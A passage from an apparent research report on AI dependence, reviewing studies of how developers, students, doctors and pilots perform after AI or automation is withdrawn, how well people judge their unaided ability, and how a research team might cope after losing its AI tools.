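Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to, though The Next Web treats the refusals as a sign of dependency and Bowley writes that developers are "so reliant on AI that they won't work without it". The developer who liked using AI too much to feel sure about returning was expressing a preference. The one who avoided 20-hour tasks objected to how long they would take by hand, which implies that he could finish them given enough time.

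Whether a developer agrees to work without AI also depends on the terms of the offer. METR asked people to give up AI on about half of their submitted tasks, chosen at random, for $50 an hour. A developer who refuses might accept if the rate were $150 or the share were a tenth. Her refusal shows that the pay was too low for her to accept those conditions, but not how long the work would take without AI.

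A developer who refuses to work without AI may also be wrong about how much time she would lose. If the developers in the first trial had been free to avoid working without AI, some would have done so because they believed it saved them time, when it did not. By late 2025 the tools were better and that belief was more likely to be true, but a refusal would not have shown whether it was.

Refusals to work without AI are weak evidence that some developers have lost skill. Developers who have become slowest without AI lose the most when it is banned, so they are probably more common among those who refuse than among those who accept. But refusals can't show how many developers have lost skill, because those who are still fast without AI but much faster with it have the same reason to refuse.

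The participant who finished none of his no-AI tasks may have been unable to do them, unwilling to spend the time, or waiting until the study ended so that he could use AI. If an organization withdrew AI, its staff could not wait for it to return, so they would have to attempt the work or leave it undone. Their speed would depend on skills that METR could not measure in him or in the people who declined to join the study.

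## How do people perform after AI help is taken away?

A removal test takes AI away from people who have been using it to test whether using it has changed what they can do alone. METR's trials of developers can't show this. Most removal tests have studied students, or adults doing short exercises. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from non-randomized studies of doctors and pilots.

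### The people who never had help

Suppose students solve 90% of their algebra problems with a chatbot and 60% after their teacher takes it away. The drop shows that the chatbot was helping them, but not that it did any harm, because they might have solved 60% before they ever used it. An experiment that takes AI away therefore needs a control group that works through the same material without AI and takes the same final test. If the control group solves 75%, having the chatbot lowered the other students' scores by 15 percentage points.

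Such a gap has three possible explanations. The chatbot users may have failed to learn a skill that the control group learned through practice, they may have lost a skill they already had, or they may be making less effort. A test at the start helps to tell these apart. If both groups began at 60%, the chatbot users missed out on learning but did not lose any skill. If they began at 70%, the chatbot users have either lost skill or stopped trying as hard. Paying them for correct answers might then show which, since people who have forgotten a method can't recall it just by trying harder.

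If an organization withdraws AI and a 10-hour task then takes its staff 16 hours, the remedy depends on the cause. If staff are giving up too easily, a firm deadline might fix the problem within days. If they are out of practice, they may need weeks of unaided work. If they joined after AI arrived and never learned the method, someone will have to teach them.

### Learning less with AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how school students performed in mathematics after AI help was taken away. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The students had four 90-minute sessions.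 Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but did not directly reveal answers, and the rest without AI. All then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who never had AI:

| Practice with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
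| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

The 17% is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, the students with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

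The hints largely prevented the harm but produced no lasting benefit. Students who received them solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but did no better on the test. The control group did worst of the three groups in practice, yet neither AI group outperformed it once the AI was removed. Because the students were learning the topics during the trial, the 17% deficit mostly reflects skill they failed to acquire.

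Professional programmers can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half of the developers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

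The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, and with only 26 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3. This is fairly good evidence that AI use lowered scores, but only an imprecise estimate of how much. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although everyone in it completed both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

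The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill staff would need most if they distrusted AI-written code. Developers without AI had probably learned more about debugging by making mistakes. The median developer in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. They sorted 24 developers into six patterns:

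| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

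The first three patterns preserved learning. Developers who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who handed over all the coding, and scored 26 percentage points higher. The slowest group learned the least, so spending longer on a task did not guarantee learning. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious, and might have scored well in any condition. Testing whether the pattern itself preserves learning would require assigning people to patterns at random, with larger groups than the two to seven people in each group here.

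The quiz was also a limited measure of skill, because developers took it minutes after an hour's study and it included no code writing. They had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less human participation, but they did not test this.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The control group scored higher on average at every level of experience. This suggests that even people with more general experience learn less about something new when they use AI.

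Trial runs for Shen and Tamkin's study also showed that it is hard to keep a control group from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of participants in the no-AI condition used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could check screen recordings.

In some studies, people only lose the benefits of AI when they lose access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants, giving them data-science abilities that they lost when they no longer had access. This result is milder than the one in the Turkish school because consultants who return to their original level are no worse off than before. It would still cause trouble for an organization that had assigned them work they could do only with AI.

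### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard after losing AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomized trials with 1,222 online participants (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, with or without a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

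| Final three problems | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and the attention checks removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

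In the second trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a short test given before anyone had AI, and the exclusion rates were almost equal. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups were interrupted. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12. The difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

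Skipping explains only part of the gap in correct answers. Of the problems they attempted, participants who had lost AI solved about 71% in the first trial, compared with 83% in the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second trial, and 83% and 90% in the reading trial. People who skip probably avoid the problems they find hardest, so the true difference in accuracy may be larger. But lower accuracy doesn't prove lower ability, because people can also answer carelessly.

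Participants who lost AI help may have done worse because they put in less effort, or because the control group had just practiced solving problems without it. Both explanations are more plausible than participants forgetting how to subtract fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect them, so working alone feels harder than before. They tested participants immediately, so the effect could have faded within hours or grown with daily use.

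In the second trial, 61% of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, participants chose how to use the AI. Those who reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had AI help. Some of that gap must come from differences between people or from chance (only 37 participants reported not using the assistant). Either could also explain some of the advantage of asking for hints.

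The participants also had little reason to persist, since they earned $2.60 to $3.40 whether they solved the problems or skipped them. A researcher who skips the hard part of an analysis, by contrast, has to explain the omission to colleagues. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other help on the final problems. If some used it anyway, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, this could have distorted the results in either direction.

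### Doctors before and after AI

None of these trials shows that people lose skills they have used for years. The most direct evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

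According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Treating every colonoscopy as independent gives almost the same interval, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

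Budzyń and colleagues had no control group of doctors whose centres never got AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. The most obvious possibility is a change in the mix of patients. Suppose doctors always find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients. The overall rate would still fall from 28.4% to 22.4% if the share of high-risk patients fell from 42% to 12%. This could happen if doctors saved the AI for the patients they worried about most, leaving fewer high-risk patients among those examined without it.

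Only a large shift in patients could explain the whole drop. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. However, an adjustment can only correct for recorded differences, and seasonal changes or a gradual trend could also have contributed. A decline in the doctors' skill or attention is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot rule out the others.

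A newer study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The outcome was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

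| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates at the end and three had higher ones, as one might expect from chance.

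Pedersen and colleagues point out that their study tested doctors after the AI was removed, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who still used it for other patients. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary, in which case an average over 100 colonoscopies could hide a poor first week. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate, and some found its alerts annoying, so they may have kept searching as carefully as before.

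The Norwegian study also lacked a control group that never had AI. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The outcome measure was less well established than the adenoma rate used in Poland. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, and their results make a large lasting loss unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

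### Pilots without automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. Cockpit automation is not generative AI, but it also takes over work that people once did themselves. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

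The pilots could still fly by hand. On the way to the airport, they flew with the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. They went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed too far from the assigned speed on 7. With full automation, the figures were 0 and 4. Casner and colleagues found no significant differences between the conditions in this phase. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised without these aids at least sometimes.

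Pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the computer that normally follows the route, only one made none of the serious errors that Casner and colleagues recorded. Seven misidentified the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation equipment, so their difficulty was working out where they were and what came next.

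Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues asked them what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but pilots who concentrate poorly might make more errors even if they had never used automation.

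All 16 pilots said they had trained extensively in the older form of navigation, and none still practised it, so they had probably lost the skill. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results and no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation. Some of the failures the pilots faced would also be difficult for anyone, such as one in which every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

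Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills last because people learn them through repetition, like riding a bike, while cognitive skills require them to stop and think. But the hand-flying result may be too optimistic. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, and according to its title, automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

### Taking over code written with AI

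Staff who lose access to AI may also have to work on what it helped produce. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI help is harder for people to extend. Developers first added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who extended them without AI.

The 75 developers in the second phase took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had just a 57% chance of finding a significant result if the true gap was half a standard deviation. About half of all participants worked in several sittings, so Borg and colleagues often relied on participants' own estimates of how long they had worked. They also excluded anyone whose code failed the final tests,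 which could hide cases where the earlier code was too confusing to extend.

This experiment varies how the code was written rather than the developers' past use of AI, so it is not a removal test. Only two developers in the second phase were habitual AI users, so the results cannot show how such users perform after losing AI. The results also date from late 2024, before coding agents were common. Agents can write far more of a program by themselves and may leave code that nobody on the team has read.

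### What applies to experienced researchers?

None of these studies tested experienced researchers on their own research before and after they lost AI. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin, whose participants included many developers with years of experience, and it concerns failing to learn new skills, not forgetting old ones. A researcher who has AI apply an unfamiliar statistical method will probably learn less about it than one who works through it herself, though this is an inference from a one-hour programming exercise.

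The problem could grow even among staff who were excellent before AI arrived. If a laboratory replaces a fifth of its methods each year, after three years its researchers will have used about half of its methods only with AI. Without AI, they could do the older half from memory, perhaps a little slowly, but might have to learn much of the rest.

The claim that experienced researchers lose existing skills rests on studies of doctors and pilots, and the two studies of doctors disagree. The pilots' results may give researchers reason to worry, because checking an analysis seems more like navigating or diagnosing a faulty instrument than like flying by hand. But those pilots had used automation for most of their careers, while few researchers have used generative AI for more than a few years, and many still read and correct its output.

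There is even less evidence that experienced researchers would make less effort. The best trials involved online participants with nothing to gain from persisting.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this uncertainty may persist. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover vast numbers of people, but they show how people use their existing abilities, not whether they are gaining new ones. For example, a company could have complete logs of its researchers' work with AI and still not know which of them could do that work alone. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning.

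## Can people judge what they could do without AI?

An organization that has never timed its staff without AI could ask them how they would manage, but their answers can mislead in either direction. Staff who overestimate how much AI helps them will usually overestimate how much they would slow down without it, which makes withdrawing it look harder than it is. If they instead overestimate their own ability, they will expect to cope, and their manager may withdraw the system without allowing for the delay.

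### How 100 minutes becomes 149

In METR's 2025 trial, a task that would take developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. By that estimate, the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8), which is 49% more than the actual 100 minutes.

If her organization can accept up to 120 minutes per task, it could withdraw AI and stay within the limit. Her estimate would persuade it not to try. The same thing happens whenever people exaggerate AI's help, even if AI does save them time:

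inferred time without AI = time with AI × believed uplift

The inferred time is too long by the same factor as the believed uplift is too high, which was about 1.5 for METR's developers.

METR did not ask the developers to make this inference, and the direct forecasts it collected of how long tasks would take without AI were about right on average. A manager could therefore have gotten an accurate figure or a very pessimistic one from the same developers, depending on what she asked.

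Someone who knows how long a task took with AI cannot overestimate both the AI's help and her own unaided speed on that task. Suppose she took 119 minutes with AI. If she thinks she would have needed 149 minutes alone, and that guess is too high, she overestimates the AI's help and underestimates her own speed. If she guesses 80 minutes and that is too low, the errors are reversed. But people can overestimate both the AI's help and their own ability if they also misjudge how well they do with AI, which is more likely when the result is a set of answers that nobody has marked yet.

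### Forecasts of very short tasks

In a larger experiment, people also accurately predicted how long tasks would take without AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long 24 small tasks would take, and had 836 people do the tasks either alone or with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks, which included naming Olympic medallists, explaining how to boil an egg and summarizing an article, each took less than five minutes.

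People working alone took 2.5 seconds less than predicted on average, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 seconds less to 15 seconds more. People working with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted. On one logic problem, the forecasters expected AI to save more than two minutes, but people with AI took almost two minutes longer than those without it, partly because the assistant's answers were long and hard to follow.

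The average error for unaided work was small because larger errors in opposite directions canceled out. People took 29 seconds longer than predicted on tasks that involved processing and combining information, and 24 seconds less than predicted on tasks that involved creating or rewriting text. The average therefore doesn't show whether a particular kind of task will take more or less time than predicted.

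Yu and colleagues also used mostly different people for the predictions and the tasks, because anyone who had already thought about a task might do it faster. The results therefore show that a group can predict a group's average time, but not that individuals can predict their own. If half the forecasters overestimated their own times by a minute and the other half underestimated theirs by a minute, the errors would cancel out in the average.

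The researchers excluded answers that were wrong or showed little effort, which made up 6.3% of the responses from people working alone. Excluding them hardly matters when nearly everyone can do the task. But an unaided attempt at research may fail altogether, and even an accurate forecast of how long successful attempts take would leave out the risk of failure, which is the biggest risk.

### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

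Evidence that people overestimate their unaided ability goes back to studies of internet search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on how searching affects people's view of their own knowledge. Participants looked up explanations online for one set of questions, then rated how well they could answer questions on other subjects. They rated themselves higher than people who had not searched.

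The change of subject rules out the simplest explanation, that searchers had learned the answers. Reading about tornadoes gives someone no reason to feel better informed about how scientists date fossils.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, tested whether reading a clear explanation is enough to make people feel clever in general, however they came across it. Across four experiments, some participants searched for explanations and others read the same explanations without searching. Those who had searched rated their ability to explain things higher, so searching itself seems to raise confidence beyond any effect of the information found.

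The higher ratings might be accurate, though, and the people who did not search might have rated themselves too low. *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) points out that Fisher and his colleagues never measured how well participants could answer the questions.

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how much they would know without the internet. If using AI has the same effect, staff who rely on it every day may sincerely report that they could manage without it when they could not.

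The effect has mostly held up. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a 2023 review of doctors' self-assessment, cites six papers that found an illusion of this kind and one, by Ferguson and colleagues, that did not replicate it. This count gives little information about the size of the effect, and it may leave out failed replications, which are often harder to publish.

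When Mattes and Pieschl did measure performance, the internet's effect on overconfidence was small. Their 166 participants wrote explanations with and without the internet, and rated their confidence on a 7-point scale before and after writing each one. Graders who did not know the condition then scored the explanations. The confidence ratings given before writing exceeded the scores by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. The published p-value of 0.031 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

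This experiment also differs from Ward's in the judgement it measured. People in the internet condition rated answers they had written with the internet, so their extra overconfidence was about their aided work. A person can overrate her aided work and still know quite well what she could write alone.

The results without the internet are more useful here, because the same people predicted how well they would do unaided and then did the work unaided. Their average error was small, but the standard deviation of the errors was 1.6 points, so many people substantially overestimated or underestimated themselves. Some of that spread may come from the scale, since a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 does not necessarily mean that someone expects a score of 5.

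### Both errors in the same people

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT-4o, which they had to consult at least once per problem. Participants then estimated how many problems they had solved and how many they would have solved without AI. The researchers compared the results with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems unaided in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues.

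| Problems solved, out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (other people) | 2.2 |
| Gain from AI | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

On average, the participants overestimated both how much AI helped them and how well they would have done alone. A manager relying on these estimates could therefore expect either too much or too little of them without AI. They estimated that they would have given 11.6 correct answers unaided, about 2 too many. Subtracting the gain they reported (4.9) from their actual score with AI (13.0) gives 8.1, which is more than 1 too few.

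Nobody tested these 246 people without AI, so the comparison assumes they were about as able as Jansen's sample. In a second study by Fernandes and colleagues, with 452 people, a new group without AI averaged 9.7, which provides some support for this assumption.

People seem to be too optimistic about problems like these with or without AI, so there is little reason to blame the chatbot for the overconfidence. In the second study, the people who worked without AI thought they had solved 13.6 problems, nearly 4 more than they had. Those with AI also overestimated their score by nearly 4. The participants in the first study had guessed their unaided score at 11.6 before they started, and solving 20 problems with ChatGPT did not change the average guess.

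Some participants in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* judged their ChatGPT-aided scores accurately, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it reports that they "all" overestimated how well they did. Participants who said they understood AI better overestimated their aided scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. The correlation is weak and relies on self-reported knowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that researchers at an AI company would be better than other people at judging their own performance.

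People overestimated their unaided work on these problems, although the developers and Yu's forecasters predicted unaided times well. Feedback may explain the difference, because people who finish a task find out roughly how long it took but may never learn whether their answer was right. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. If it is true, staff will be better at predicting how long an analysis would take them without AI than how many mistakes it would contain.

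### Why a fixed discount does not work

If everyone overestimated themselves by the same amount, a manager could subtract it. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that shows why this fails. Each person has a skill level θ, and her expected share of correct answers is Φ(θ), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. The share she believes she got right is

believed share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

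Here b is the bias shared by everyone in a group, and σ measures how poorly its members judge their own skill. If σ is 1, everyone is too optimistic by the same amount on the θ scale. If σ is larger than 1, beliefs bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves most. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, and some regard it as partly a statistical artefact. Treating skill and noise separately in the model is meant to avoid that artefact.

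For people working without AI, the central estimates were b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 in Jansen's sample, and b = 0.75 and σ = 1.53 in the second study's group. Putting these values into the formula gives the following beliefs:

| True unaided score, out of 20 | Believed score, Jansen's sample | Believed score, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 16.5 |

In the second study, subtracting the average overestimate of 3.9 would work well for someone with a middling score. But the weak performer would appear to score 6.5 instead of 5, and the strong one 12.6 instead of 15. The manager would trust the weak performer too much and overlook some of her best people.

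The same discount would be much less accurate for Jansen's sample, whose members were only slightly too optimistic on average. A person in that sample who truly scores 15 already underestimates herself, and subtracting 3.9 would lower her estimate to 10. Both groups did the same 20 problems without AI, so a discount measured on the right task can still be wrong for a different group of people.

Ward's participants became more optimistic after briefly using Google. Over months or years, people may also remember a level of skill they no longer have. Suppose a member of Team B from the earlier example needed 10 hours for a task before she had AI, and now needs 8 hours with it and 16 without it. If she estimates her time without AI from memory, she says 10 hours, which is far too optimistic. If she believes that AI has tripled her speed, she multiplies 8 by 3 and says 24, which is far too pessimistic.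 If her work had kept her in practice, 10 hours would have been correct.

People also misjudge how often they use AI, so managers who ask staff how much they still do by hand may get inaccurate answers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks but used it on 47%. On the easy versions, they predicted 20% and used it on 38%. Using AI on a task doesn't show that a person needed it, and the experiment found no savings in time or effort. But logs of AI use would be a better guide to who is still in practice than staff's own accounts.

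### Predictions that someone checks

A self-report becomes much more useful if the person makes a specific prediction and then does the work without AI. Suppose five researchers each predict 10 hours for comparable analyses, and the analyses take them 8, 9, 10, 14 and 19 hours. The average is 12, so a manager could add 20% to the group's predictions when planning a whole project. She would also see that one researcher took almost twice as long as predicted, which matters if that person is the only one who knows the method.

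The correction applies to those people and that kind of work. It is also only a first estimate, since five results can easily mislead.

A question about what people could do without AI has to specify what other help they will have. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that mistaking outside information for one's own knowledge does little harm if the same sources will be available on the job. This implies that people should assess themselves with only the resources they will have later. For researchers planning to work without AI, that might mean predicting their performance while they have search engines and colleagues but no chatbot.

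Staff also need to know what counts as a good result. Participants' confidence matched their scores better when Mattes and Pieschl showed them the scoring scheme. They saw it only for their last two questions, so practice could have contributed to the improvement, but the researchers report similar results from a comparison between different people. A researcher who knows that a reviewer will rerun her analysis and look for particular kinds of error can make a more meaningful prediction than one who is asked only whether she would "manage".

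A prediction of hours should come with a probability of success, because some people will not finish. One way to check that probability is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If a researcher gives herself a 90% chance on each of ten tasks and completes six, her score is 0.33. If she had said 60%, it would have been 0.24. The score penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so she gains nothing by deliberately predicting low.

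Rewarding people for accurate estimates is probably not enough without a test. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered participants a bonus for accurate estimates, but participants still overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points. The bonus was only 50 pence, and participants received no marks until they had given their estimates.

Being tested can also change how well people predict and how fast they work. A researcher who expected an analysis to take 10 hours and spent 19 will probably predict better next time, and the practice may make her faster. Both benefits may fade once she returns to working with AI, so a prediction that was accurate in January may no longer be accurate by December.

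## Would a research team that lost its AI tools perform like a no-AI group?

A researcher who takes 10 hours over an analysis in a no-AI condition still works in an organization that uses AI widely. Her colleagues use it to review her code, and she will have it back for her next task. If the organization withdrew its AI systems, the same analysis might take her longer than 10 hours in the first week and less in the third month. Many differences between an experiment and a withdrawal make the experiment overestimate how capable people would be after losing AI, but some have the opposite effect.

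### Why the no-AI times may be too short

Participants in trials like METR's stay in practice because they switch between tasks with and without AI. Someone whose team hands all its coding to agents may not have written a function herself for a year, so her first week without them would probably go worse than a participant's no-AI tasks. Working by hand for two hours between AI-aided tasks is also less tiring than doing it for a full week. And participants can keep tasks they dread doing by hand out of the experiment, as many did in METR's second study.

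METR asked for tasks of two hours or less in its first trial, but a research project can last for months. Adding up the times for a project's parts underestimates the total, because it leaves out the work of choosing the parts, fitting them together and starting again when an approach fails. It also leaves out the time people spend waiting for each other. Suppose three researchers each do one analysis for a report, and each analysis is equally likely to take 6 hours or 14. An analysis takes 10 hours on average, but the report can't be finished until all three are done. Seven times out of eight, at least one takes 14 hours, so the average wait is 13 hours. The same problem applies to projects done with AI, so short tasks may give roughly the right uplift but underestimate the hours a project takes.

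Most trials assume that one participant's results don't depend on whether other people have AI. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is hard to avoid in a research team. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours on her part of a project, a colleague with AI reviews her code in 1 hour, and an agent watches her training run overnight. If the team loses its AI tools, the review takes 3 hours and someone has to spend 2 hours watching the run. The researcher still needs 10 hours, but the team's total rises from 11 hours to 15. An experiment that times only the researcher wouldn't measure the increase.

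Internal tools can depend on AI as well. A program that sorts error reports may call a language model without its users knowing, and it would stop working as soon as the team lost AI. Interference can also make an experiment underestimate how well a team would perform without AI. Colleagues with AI may send a researcher who lacks it far more code to review than they could write by hand, and that extra work would disappear if the colleagues lost AI too.

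Participants agree in advance to work without AI, and they know when they will get it back. They can leave a difficult problem until then, or work harder for a few days than they could for months. A real loss can come without warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12 the company received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for all its customers.

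An organization that withdraws AI because it no longer trusts it also has to check the work that AI has already done. A no-AI condition leaves out this checking, which could be the largest burden of all. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes a project in which the model researched and wrote a paper on higher education, using more than 80 agents over nearly 15 hours. The author thought the result was good but expected to need days, and probably more, to be sure where its value lay, even though the subject was close to his own field. This is one person's guess about one paper, and looking for hidden errors might take more or less time than judging a paper's value.

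A team of ten with 350 working hours a week might still rely on 60 analyses that AI helped to produce. Checking them at 15 hours each would take 900 hours, or about five weeks if the team spent half its time on it. During those weeks, the team would complete only half as many new analyses as it otherwise could without AI. Some of the old analyses would fail, and the team would have to redo them along with any later work that relied on them. It could save time by checking the most important results first and abandoning some of the others.

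### Why an early test may be too pessimistic

People who lose AI may get faster again as they recover old habits. A member of Team B from the earlier example needed 10 hours for a task before she had AI and now needs 16 without it. If her extra time halves every four weeks, the task will take her 13 hours after four weeks, 11.5 after eight and 10.75 after twelve. Her average over the twelve weeks is about 12.5 hours. A manager who tested her on the first day and used the result to plan the whole quarter would allow 28% too much time.

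The recovery rate in this example is invented. Real recovery could be slower or stop well short of 10 hours, and it would not help with methods that people have only ever used with AI.

A team that lost its AI tools could also drop some tasks, whereas an experiment usually fixes the task list in advance. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. Anthropic's staff reported that they would have skipped 27% of their Claude-assisted work without AI. If the team dropped the same share of its tasks, its unaided work would fall from 1,000 hours to 730. Some of the dropped work would have been useful, though, such as a check that nobody would bother to run by hand but that might catch a serious error.

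Managers can reassign work too. Suppose one researcher needs 6 hours for a statistical analysis and 14 for a piece of code, while a colleague needs 14 for the analysis and 6 for the code. If an experimenter assigns the tasks at random, each takes 10 hours on average. A manager who knows her staff can get each done in 6. But weeks without AI could wear people down, and some might leave for an employer that still has it.

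### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

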